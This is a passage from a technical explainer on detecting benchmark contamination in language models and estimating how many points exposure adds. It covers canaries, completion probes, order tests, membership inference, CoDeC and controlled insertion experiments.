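or about 1 in 1.4 million. The first term covers the eight ways to match exactly seven phrases, and the second covers matching all eight. The same formula gives the other thresholds.

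| Matches out of eight | Chance that a clean model gets at least this many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.50% |
| 5 | 0.043% |
| 7 | 0.000073% |

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned five open models for one pass on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after replacing a tenth of the items with planted ones. Before fine-tuning, no model matched more than one of the eight phrases. Afterwards, four models matched all eight and the fifth matched seven. When the researchers mixed the roughly 1,500 MMLU-Pro items with 5,200 from another benchmark, the models still matched between five and eight.

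The method was less sensitive on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, where the planted "answer" was an opening phrase such as "Thank you for your question!" One contaminated model matched only four of eight planted answers. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 5.02% for that result, but its formula gives 0.50%.

These experiments used at most a few million tokens, so they don't show whether a model would still learn the planted answers if they were scattered among trillions of pre-training tokens. The official score also has to exclude the planted items. If they made up a tenth of a ten-option test, a clean model that answered every question correctly would score about 91% against the published key.

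### Leaks that planted marks miss

None of these marks can help with a benchmark that is already public, because unmarked copies already circulate. Even a mark added before release may be lost or removed. Someone who pastes the questions into a spreadsheet may leave out the canary, and a developer who wants to cheat can reword the questions to weaken a watermark or delete the items with trigger phrases. Sander and colleagues say their method is mainly for accidental contamination.

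Planted marks usually don't reveal semantic duplicates either. A textbook problem that happens to match a test item never had a mark. Rewording and translation, as in the QA-base collection used for Soofi S, would normally remove a canary and disrupt a watermark.

A detected mark does not show how much contamination inflated the score. STAMP detected questions that appeared only once among billions of training tokens, and a single appearance may add little or nothing to the score.

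## Testing a model when its training data is closed

Few benchmarks contain planted marks, and few developers publish their training data, so an auditor often has only the model to test. Some tests for memorisation need only the text the model writes, and others also need its token probabilities. Both kinds can suggest memorisation where there is none, usually because the wording is predictable or because the two sets of questions being compared differ in other ways.

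### Completing a question from its opening words

In a completion probe, the auditor cuts a test question partway through, gives the model the first part as raw text and compares its continuation with the real ending. The model outputs its most probable token at each step, so the result doesn't depend on random sampling. The end of a question, unlike a canary string, is often easy to guess.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran this probe on Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. One problem begins "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B correctly continued "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power?" and then solved the problem. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, made up a different question about divisors.

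The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing 60% of it.

| Problem set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (school competition) | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath (2022) | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

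Qwen2.5-Math-7B's recall fell from 20% on one year's AIME to zero on the next, which had the same format but came out after the model. When shown only 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, the model still answered 53.6% of them correctly, often before the text had said what to find. On LiveMathBench, which also came out after the model, it answered only 2% correctly. These results are hard to explain unless MATH-500, or something very close to it, was in the training data.

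### Why random rewards seemed to work

The finding changed how researchers interpreted a puzzling result about reinforcement learning. In the usual method for mathematics, a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH-500 also rose when the rewards were random, while Llama models gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues suspected that the training was bringing out remembered answers, though another possible explanation was that Qwen was so good at mathematics that almost any training would bring the ability out.

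To test this, they generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operators, which could not have been in the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on another 300. After training with correct rewards, the model did better than the best of its 16 attempts before training. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards made performance collapse.

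Wu and colleagues also explain how random rewards could strengthen a model's memory of answers. The training algorithm discourages large changes in a token's probability, in their example changes of more than 20% above or below its starting value. Random rewards raise and lower the probability equally often, so on average they have an effect only at these limits, where they push the probability back. A token that starts at 50% can cross either limit, at 40% or 60%. A token that starts at 85% can't cross its upper limit, which would be 102%, so it can only be pushed back up from the lower one. The model therefore becomes more certain of tokens it already considered very likely, which on MATH-500 included the digits of correct answers.

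This is good evidence that random rewards taught the model no new mathematics, but weaker evidence that memorisation explains the whole gain on MATH-500. A model can be nearly certain of an answer because it has worked it out, and the same mechanism would strengthen that answer too. The arithmetic task also differed from MATH-500 in more than whether the model had seen it before. Its answers were long decimals, so the researchers replaced the usual right-or-wrong reward with a graded one. Much of the apparent gain also came from formatting. Before any reinforcement learning, the model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message, and 72.2% without it. Training mostly brought it up to the second figure. Whatever the mix of causes, a gain by a Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500 is poor evidence for a new training method unless it also appears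 on fresh problems and in other model families.

### When the ending is easy to guess

The first eleven words of the baker problem from the first section are *A baker fills 6 boxes with 8 rolls each, then sells*, and the remaining seven are *15 rolls. How many rolls are left?* A model that had never seen the problem might well complete it with *12 rolls. How many rolls are left?* An exact-match rule would not count this as memorised, but many audits use ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Six of the seven words match, so the score is 6/7, or about 0.86. A common threshold is 0.75, so the audit would flag the problem as memorised even though the model got the only unpredictable word wrong.

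*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this happens by running the probe on seven open-weight models, with MATH-500 as the suspect benchmark and 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026 as controls. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ROUGE-L rule flagged 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with at most eight words left, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25. In MATH-500, 36% of problems have at most eight words left at a 60% cut, and 73% do at an 80% cut.

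On the AIME controls, exact match gave no false positives when the models saw 40% or 60% of the problem, but it flagged 8.6% when they saw 80%. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find *m* + *n*", which may be all that is left to complete after 80%. Three of the seven models might have seen AIME 2025, but the rate was still 6.2% on AIME 2026, which is newer than all seven. At the 8.6% rate, a model that had never seen MATH-500 would complete 43 of its 500 problems exactly.

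Wu and colleagues' main result still holds after this audit, because they used exact match and a 60% cut. Their figures for an 80% cut, such as 65.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, are somewhat less reliable, because their own table shows Llama 3.1 8B completing 10% of AIME 2025 at that cut.

Anand expected stock phrases such as "Express your answer as a common fraction" to cause many of the false alarms, but comparing the endings with those of other problems of similar length explained only 21% of the flags. More often, the start of a problem determined its end, for example when the last words repeated a quantity defined earlier.

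Other models can serve as a control for this kind of predictability, since an ending that anyone could guess should be easy for all of them. Anand therefore kept a flag only if models from other families did poorly on the same problem, with a median ROUGE-L below 0.5. At a 60% cut, this reduced the flags for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% of MATH-500 to 11.4%, and those for Qwen3-4B from 9.4% to 1.4%. Across all three cuts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept flags on 9.8% to 12.0% of problems, while every model outside the Qwen2.5 family had 3.4% or less. However, a problem that every family has memorised also loses its flag under this rule, so the test can show that one family stands out but not that the others haven't memorised problems too.

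### Contaminated models that pass, and completed texts that were never in the data

A completion probe can also miss contamination. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on text written by its reasoning model R1. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the original model completes 54.6% of the problems exactly, and the distilled model completes 2.6%. An auditor who tested only the distilled model would have found almost no sign of contamination. The distilled model may have forgotten the problems, or it may still benefit from having seen them even though it can't recite them. Anand's data are consistent with both explanations.

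Anand also tested Olmo 3. Its training data is public but not yet searchable in the same way, so Anand searched its predecessor's data and a large web corpus instead. At a 60% cut, the probe flagged 1 of the 28 problems that shared a 15-word run with the web corpus, and 16 of the 163 that shared no such run with either collection. The flags for this model appear to reflect how predictable the problems are rather than whether the model had seen them.

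Even a long exact completion does not prove that the same text was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that each model could complete exactly from the first 25 tokens. The 1.6-billion-parameter model could complete 151,598 such passages. After they deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and retrained the model from scratch, it could still complete up to 40% of them.

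The researchers looked up some of these passages and found near-duplicates in the training data every time. When they deleted any stretch of text that had even five consecutive tokens in common with a passage, the share fell to about 1%, and more of what remained was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case that required what they call creative generalisation.

If a model completes a long, unpredictable benchmark question exactly, it has almost certainly seen that question or a close variant. The result still matters to an audit because a variant can give away the answer too, but the auditor can't conclude that the benchmark's own file was in the training data. A developer could truthfully report that an overlap search found nothing, even though the model can recite the test.

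### Guessing a hidden answer option

*Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) introduced a probe for multiple-choice tests. The auditor hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to fill it in. Someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer, but should have no way of knowing the exact wording of a wrong one. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), an audit of MMLU, puts the chance that a model would match the hidden option exactly without having seen it before at about zero.

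That is reasonable for a long, oddly worded option, but not for a short one. Suppose the baker problem had the options 33, 63, 20 and a hidden fourth. A model might guess 48, the number of rolls before the sale, because test writers often include the answer you get by stopping one step early. The "True, False" options in some MMLU questions are even easier to guess.

Newly written questions give a better baseline for how often a model guesses hidden options than assuming the rate would be zero. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied the probe to new machine-learning and finance questions and to three existing benchmarks, using only items with short or numerical options. All three models tested guessed a small percentage of the hidden options in the new questions, far less than in the existing benchmarks. The difference is consistent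 with contamination of the older benchmarks, but it could also arise if the new questions have less predictable wrong options, so the comparison depends on how similar the two sets of questions are.

### Testing whether a model prefers the published order

Tests on token probabilities can detect text that a model has memorised too weakly to recite. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes an order test, which uses the fact that a benchmark file lists its questions in a particular order. If that order is arbitrary, there is no reason to expect a model that has never seen the file to assign it a higher probability than any other order, but a model trained on the file may have learned the order and so give it a higher probability.

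The auditor joins the questions into one long text, records the log-probability the model gives it, then shuffles the questions and repeats. With *m* shuffles, the p-value is

*p* = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1).

If 2 of 99 shuffles are more probable than the published order, *p* = 3/100 = 0.03. If none are, *p* = 0.01, the lowest value 99 shuffles can give. A p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles, each requiring a pass through the whole benchmark.

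To reduce the computation, Oren and colleagues cut the file into blocks of consecutive questions and shuffle within each block. For every block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published version. Without contamination, these differences should average zero, and a *t*-test checks whether they do. Suppose the differences for 50 blocks have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2. A difference of 0.6 means the published order is about 1.8 times as probable as a typical shuffle. The standard error is 2/√50 = 0.28, so *t* = 0.6/0.28 = 2.1 and *p* is about 0.02. If the mean were 2 with the same standard deviation, *p* would be below one in a hundred million.

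To find out how often a test set must appear in the training data for the test to detect it, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, each a known number of times. All seven test sets that appeared at least ten times had p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. The three that appeared once had p-values between 0.16 and 0.48, so the test did not detect them. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

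Oren and colleagues then applied the test to four public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and eight benchmarks. The clearest result was *p* = 0.001 for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But they ran 31 tests, and 31 independent tests on clean models would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time, so they rightly treat the result as borderline.

The guarantee against false alarms fails if the published order is not arbitrary. Some benchmarks number their questions or place near-identical ones side by side, and then any competent model might assign a higher probability to the original order. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files. As a check, they ran the test on BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers and had seen none of the benchmarks. Benchmark makers could remove the problem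 by shuffling their questions before release and saying so.

The test also detects only copies of the file that keep the questions in their published order. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that it misses paraphrases, reordered copies and questions that leaked one at a time.

### Membership inference on single questions

Membership inference methods score each text separately. Min-K% Prob, for instance, uses the text's least probable tokens. Researchers usually report accuracy as AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

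Published AUCs have often been well above that, but many of the comparisons were unfair. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its training texts from Wikipedia articles about events before a model's cutoff and its unseen texts from articles about later events, so the two groups differ in topic and vocabulary. Das and colleagues, cited by Braun, showed that a classifier with no access to the model could separate the groups on several such test sets, so a high score on them does not show that a method detects memorisation.

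Duan and colleagues tested methods of this kind on models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, comparing training and held-out texts from the same corpus, the Pile. The methods did barely better than chance, as Braun also reports. Most training texts appeared about once among hundreds of billions of tokens, which leaves a very faint trace. Many held-out texts also have near-duplicates in the training set, which makes seen and unseen texts harder to tell apart.

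Examining models' internal activations has not solved the problem so far. Braun trained simple classifiers on these activations and tried to subtract the effect of surface differences between the two sets of texts. One result had a p-value of 0.0075, but it rose to 0.0745 when Braun accounted for uncertainty in the correction. Braun reached no verdict on any model, including some that other researchers had deliberately contaminated.

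### Dataset inference

Dataset inference combines many weak signals that a model was trained on a benchmark. The auditor computes several membership scores for every item in the suspect benchmark and in a reference set the model has not seen, then tests whether the two sets' average scores differ.

Suppose training on an item raises its score by only a tenth of a standard deviation. A seen item will then score higher than an unseen one only 53% of the time, which is too close to chance to show whether the model was trained on a single question. With 1,000 items in each set, the standard error of the difference between the averages is √(2/1,000) = 0.045 standard deviations. The difference is therefore 2.2 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.01.

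The same arithmetic makes the method fragile. If the reference questions are slightly longer or harder and this shifts their scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, a clean model gets the same p-value. Adding more items would make the false result look more certain.

Because a good reference set is hard to find, a variant called post-hoc dataset inference generates one. The auditor trains a small model on half of the available text, then has it write new endings for passages from the other half. The auditor then trains one classifier to tell real endings from generated ones using the text alone, and another that also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the second classifier does better, that is evidence that the suspect model was trained on the real endings.

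### CoDeC

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs no reference set. The method, CoDeC, measures how well the model predicts a benchmark item on its own, then measures again after showing it another item from the same benchmark. The added example normally improves prediction on unfamiliar data because it reveals the format and style. If the model already learned these in training, the example adds little and may disrupt its recall of memorised text.

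The CoDeC score is the share of items whose tokens have a lower average log-probability when an example precedes the item. For instance, an item counts towards contamination if its average falls from −2.0 to −2.1, but not if it rises to −1.8. As few as 100 items give a stable score. When the researchers fine-tuned four models on a dataset, the dataset's score rose above 90% each time.

Across 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated datasets in the training data from datasets outside it with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. But the unseen datasets were published after the model's cutoff, so they also differed from the training sets in source and style. The result shows that CoDeC can tell familiar kinds of text from unfamiliar ones. To audit a benchmark, it would also have to tell a seen question from an unseen one of the same kind.

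Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high contamination score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data, since similar data can have the same effect. After they fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, the score was also high for MMLU questions the model had never seen. This is useful to an auditor who is worried about exposure to similar data, but a developer who trained only on a benchmark's official training questions, as the rules usually allow, could get a high contamination score on the test questions too.

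### How often three of these methods are right

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested dataset inference, its post-hoc variant and CoDeC on 25 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They chose models and datasets for which they knew what had been used in training. The models included general models, medical models and a family of Polish ones. Of 335 verdicts, 201 (60%) were correct. The totals by method are below, with inconclusive CoDeC scores counted as failures.

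| Method | Correct verdicts | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | Reference questions unlike the suspect ones; weak signals in small datasets |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | Generated text too easy to tell from real text |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | Similar scores for seen and unseen parts of a dataset |

Dataset inference did best when the reference set truly matched the text being tested. On four parts of the Pile, with held-out text from the same source as the reference, it gave 28 correct verdicts out of 32. It did worse on OLMo 2, whose developers had trained it on GSM8K's training questions but not on those of MMLU or of DROP, a reading test. The method detected the GSM8K questions in all three sizes of the model, but it also wrongly flagged the MMLU and DROP training questions every time. This is probably because it used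 each benchmark's test questions as the reference, and benchmark makers don't always write or select training and test questions in the same way. On medical models, it missed MedQA's training questions in every model that had been trained on them.

The post-hoc variant failed because benchmarks such as GSM8K contain too little text to train a convincing generator. Trained on 2,000 documents, the generator wrote endings for web pages that a text-only classifier could tell from real ones with an AUC of about 88%, so membership scores added little. With reference text from a generator trained on nearly the full data, that AUC fell to about 55%, and correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

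For every size of model, CoDeC flagged both the training text and the held-out text from all four parts of the Pile as seen in training, so it was right exactly half the time. But it ranked broad groups sensibly on OLMo 2, with pre-training sources highest, post-training datasets in the middle and unseen benchmarks lowest. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest using it to compare many models on one dataset and look for outliers.

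A percentage of correct verdicts can also make a method look better than it is. The post-hoc variant was right in 13 of its 15 verdicts on OLMo 2, but the correct answer was "not trained" in 12 of the 15, so a method that always gave that answer would have done almost as well. An auditor choosing between methods needs separate figures for how often each one flags clean models and how often it catches contaminated ones.

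### What later training does to the evidence

Most of these methods were designed for models fresh from pre-training, but the models people use have been trained further. This can change the results a lot, as Wu and colleagues' data on Qwen3-14B, a later Alibaba model, show. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the base version completed the rest exactly for 43.6% of them, and the post-trained version for only 7.4%. Both scored 74.0% on the full problems in the same set-up. We cannot tell from the probe how much of the post-trained model's score still depended on exposure to the problems.

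*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detection methods under controlled conditions, on models fine-tuned on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Several methods detected the contamination at first. After a short period of ordinary reinforcement learning, the signals weakened for all the methods, but much of the score inflation remained. The training had made the models more confident in general, so their probabilities for seen and unseen questions moved closer together. The models had not simply forgotten the questions.

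Detection was harder still when the contamination came last, in a model that already wrote out its reasoning before answering. Nearly all the methods performed close to chance. One reason is that the auditor has the questions and answers but not the written reasoning that the model trained on. Another is that the model became more confident on unseen questions of the same kind, so there was little difference between those and the questions it had trained on. Wang and colleagues conclude that a dishonest developer could inflate a score and leave little evidence. The same could happen by accident, since reinforcement learning is now a normal part of training.

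If the developer has released the base model, the auditor should test both it and the finished model. Post-training may have introduced further contamination, so finding none in the base model doesn't show that the finished model is free of it.

### Rules for running these tests

Every test needs a control set of questions that the model can't have seen and that resemble the benchmark in topic, style, length and difficulty. The model can't have seen questions published after its training cutoff, but these often don't resemble the benchmark closely enough. Braun proposes that someone who reads only the text should be unable to tell which set a question came from. An auditor can check this by training a classifier on the text alone, and should not use the control set if the classifier can tell the two sets apart. The best control is a random part of the benchmark that its makers held back before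 release.

For completion probes, the auditor should show the model at most 60% of the question, require an exact match and report results by the number of words hidden. Anand suggests counting only questions with at least 15 words hidden. The auditor should fix these settings before the test, because trying several cut-offs and reporting the most striking result will produce false alarms.

An auditor should report the false-positive rate and the number of controls behind it. Wu and colleagues found no exact completions among 130 later problems at a 60% cut, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, or about 11 problems in a benchmark of 500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 273 of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Even if those problems were several times as predictable as the controls, guessing could not explain so large a gap. If a model completed only 15 of the 500, however,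 130 controls would be too few to support an accusation against its developer.

A negative result is weak evidence and should come with a statement of what the test could have found. For the order test on a model like the one Oren and colleagues trained, a fair statement would be "no sign that the file appeared ten or more times in its published order". The training data could still include a single copy, a reworded copy or a copy whose traces later training has weakened. Where the weights are available, the auditor can also fine-tune a copy of the model on some of the questions and check whether the test detects them. If it doesn't, its negative result on the original model is no evidence that the training data was clean. Even if it does, the test has passed only an easy case, because questions learned at the very end of training usually leave a stronger trace than questions seen once among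 trillions of words.

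## Estimating how many points exposure adds

A model may gain nothing from training on a test question, because it could already answer the question or because later training erased the effect. Meta searched the training data of its Llama 3 models and flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, as contaminated. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) nevertheless reports virtually no effect on the score. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) compared the accuracy of over 20 models on exposed and clean questions, and found that exposure did not raise it uniformly. An auditor who finds test questions in the training data therefore has to estimate how many points they added.

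### Comparing exposed and clean questions

The simplest estimate divides the benchmark into exposed items, which a search found in the training data, and clean items, which it did not. If *c* is the share of exposed items, then

score = (1 − *c*) × accuracy on clean items + *c* × accuracy on exposed items.

Suppose 30% of the items are exposed, and the model gets 70% of the clean items and 90% of the exposed ones right. Its score is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 90% = 76%. If it would have got 70% of the exposed items right without having seen them, it would have scored 70% overall, so exposure added 6 points.

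A model would often do better on the exposed items than on the others even if it had never seen them. Braun points out that easy questions tend to be shorter and more formulaic, so they are more likely to recur online. Widely discussed subjects cause a similar problem, because a model can learn the answer from ordinary pages without ever seeing the test question.

Braun's remedy is to measure each item's difficulty by the share of reference models that answer it correctly, then compare exposed and clean items of similar difficulty. The reference models should predate the benchmark or have training data that someone has checked. In the example above, the reference models might divide the items like this:

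| | Share of clean items | Accuracy on clean items | Share of exposed items | Accuracy on exposed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Hard | 50% | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 100% | 90% |

Without exposure, we would expect the model to answer 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the exposed items correctly, not 70%. Exposure then added 8 points on those items and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points to the whole score, less than half the first estimate. However, matching by difficulty depends on how well the reference models' results separate easy items from hard ones, and models that predate a benchmark may fail nearly all of its items.

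The simple estimate can also be too low. The hardest questions may attract the most discussion, and exposure to some questions may help with the rest. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned small models on half of a set of 120 arithmetic questions and measured how much better the models did on the original wording than on rewrites. For SmolLM2-360M, this advantage was 2.0 points larger than for models trained on unrelated arithmetic problems. But it was no larger on the half the model had seen than on the other half, so comparing the two halves would have shown no effect.

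Comparing older models with newer ones doesn't solve the problem either. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, grouped 69 models by whether their training cutoff came before or after a benchmark's release. For GSM8K, the estimated effect of exposure was positive when every question counted equally and negative when more precise estimates counted for more. The unexposed group was a few old, weak models, so a fair comparison wasn't possible.

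### How ConTAM chooses what counts as exposed

The estimate also depends on how much overlap makes an item "exposed". *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConTAM, a method that sets this threshold separately for each model and benchmark. ConTAM uses the estimated performance gain (EPG), the score on the full benchmark minus the score on the clean items. In the example, the EPG is 76 − 70 = 6 points, the same as the simple estimate.

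ConTAM first gives each item a contamination score from 0 to 1, such as the share of the item taken up by its longest match in the training data. It then tries different thresholds and picks the one with the highest

*z* = EPG ÷ (σ/√*N*),

where *N* is the number of clean items and σ is the standard deviation of the results on the full benchmark, here √(0.76 × 0.24) = 0.43. The next table assumes that the benchmark has 500 items and the model has really seen 150 of them. A lax threshold also flags 150 items that share only stock phrases with the training data, and a strict one finds just 50 of the 150.

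| Threshold | Items flagged | Clean items | Accuracy on clean items | EPG | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 300 | 200 | 70.0% | 6.0 points | 2.0 |
| Middle | 150 | 350 | 70.0% | 6.0 points | 2.6 |
| Strict | 50 | 450 | 74.4% | 1.6 points | 0.8 |

The lax and middle thresholds give the same EPG, but *z* is higher for the middle one because it leaves more clean items. The strict threshold leaves 100 exposed items in the clean group, which hides most of the gain.

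Singh and colleagues applied the method to 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. They estimated that exposure added 18 points to the largest model's score on HumanEval and 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. That model was Llama 1 65B. These gains are much larger than most developers had reported, and Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to poorly chosen overlap rules. The larger Llama models gained more than the smaller ones on some benchmarks. They gained less on others, such as TriviaQA, probably because they already did well on the clean questions.

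The method still doesn't show whether the flagged questions were easier to begin with. It may even favour rules that pick out easy questions, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, because it chooses the threshold with the clearest gain. One of their examples is a GSM8K question about the wheels needed for 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles. The closest match in the training data was a phrase about 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. The two larger Llama models answered the question correctly and the two smaller ones didn't, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that the larger models benefited from the match. It seems more likely that the larger models were better at arithmetic, since nothing in the phrase helps answer the question.

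ConTAM also needs enough clean items to compare with. Meta used ConTAM for Llama 3, but the search flagged so much of MMLU-Pro that Meta couldn't estimate a gain. If the search misses reworded copies, they stay in the clean group and make the gain look smaller.

### Adding test questions on purpose

Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing at random which test questions to put in the training data. The exposed and clean questions are then equally hard on average, so a difference in accuracy beyond chance must come from exposure.

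Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted some questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data 4 to 144 times and held out another 10,000. The models in the table were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal after the model that popularised it.

| Parameters | Held-out questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
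|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added about 6 points for the smallest model and more than 15 for the two largest. The held-out column is a fair baseline because Bordt and colleagues had removed near-duplicate questions, and a heavily contaminated model did no better on the held-out questions than a clean one.

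In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks, including the common-sense tests HellaSwag and PIQA. But on WinoGrande, which asks which of two words fits a gap in a sentence, more copies lowered accuracy when the training data contained the questions in multiple-choice form and the test compared completed sentences.

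In a later experiment, Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned four models on the published wording of 100 GSM8K questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on those questions, relative to questions they had left out, and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing the original questions with the paraphrases would therefore have revealed only 6 of the 25 points. The share of the gain that carried over to the paraphrases is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%.

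Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raises scores but rarely changes the order of models on a leaderboard. They ranked 47 public models on original questions and again on paraphrases, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. But if contaminated models keep much of their advantage on paraphrases, both rankings could be distorted in the same way. A ranking on newly generated questions is better evidence, and its correlation with the original ranking was still 0.972.

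### Tests that require a written solution

In most of these experiments, the model only had to give the right option a higher probability than a few wrong ones. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied MATH, where the model has to write out a solution. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch and included up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems, with their solutions, in the training data.

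With ten or fewer copies of the test set in the training data, accuracy stayed near that of clean models. At around 100 copies, it jumped to nearly the maximum. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the largest model's training data and about a fifth of the smallest's, far more than an accidental leak would normally contribute.

Even a single copy made the correct solutions much more probable, although it hardly affected accuracy. A small increase in probability can decide a multiple-choice question, but to recite a solution the model has to get a long run of tokens right. With a constant 99% chance of producing each remembered token, it would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. At 99.9% per token, the 400-token figure would rise to 67%. In practice, Schaeffer and colleagues found that models usually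 became more certain as they went along, and after enough copies this happened so quickly that length hardly mattered.

The effect of exposure also depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one (at 0, it never does). Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved accuracy in models trained on ten copies or fewer, but cut it by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated ones. In the largest model trained on 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on 400-token solutions.

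Sampling at a high temperature can disrupt genuine reasoning as well as the recall of memorised solutions, so Schaeffer and colleagues go too far in calling it a "truth serum" for contamination when a model can do the mathematics. It may also have little effect on a model that has memorised only the final answer, because that answer is just a few tokens long.

### How further training erases the gain

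Companies usually train models on far more than the Chinchilla-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, and extra training on new text weakens the effect of a leak. In Bordt and colleagues' smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points after twice the optimal amount of training, but had no detectable effect after 15 times the optimal amount. Schaeffer and colleagues saw the same tendency on MATH, where new data made the test solutions more probable for clean models and less probable for heavily contaminated ones.

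To measure how quickly a model forgets benchmark questions, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies during one stretch of training and then continued with clean text. After about 12 billion more tokens, the 124-million-parameter model did no better on questions it had seen than on unseen ones, even when it had seen them 144 times. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, some of the advantage remained.

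They then tested OLMo-7B, an open model, partway through its original training. Training it on four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain, leaving about 2 points on HellaSwag and PIQA and no significant gain on the other two benchmarks.

One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks all the model's weights slightly at every step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − 0.00003. After 100,000 steps, only about 5% of an earlier update remains. In experiments, Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot questions faster than this calculation implies. They used the calculation to estimate that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. The calculation is a rough guide,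 because an early update also influences the updates that follow it.

The effect of a leak depends on its timing as well as its size. When Wei and colleagues inserted test questions only in the first quarter of training, the final model showed no sign of having memorised them. When they inserted questions only in the last quarter, the model showed stronger signs of memorisation than when the same number were spread over the whole run.

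### How post-training can bring it back

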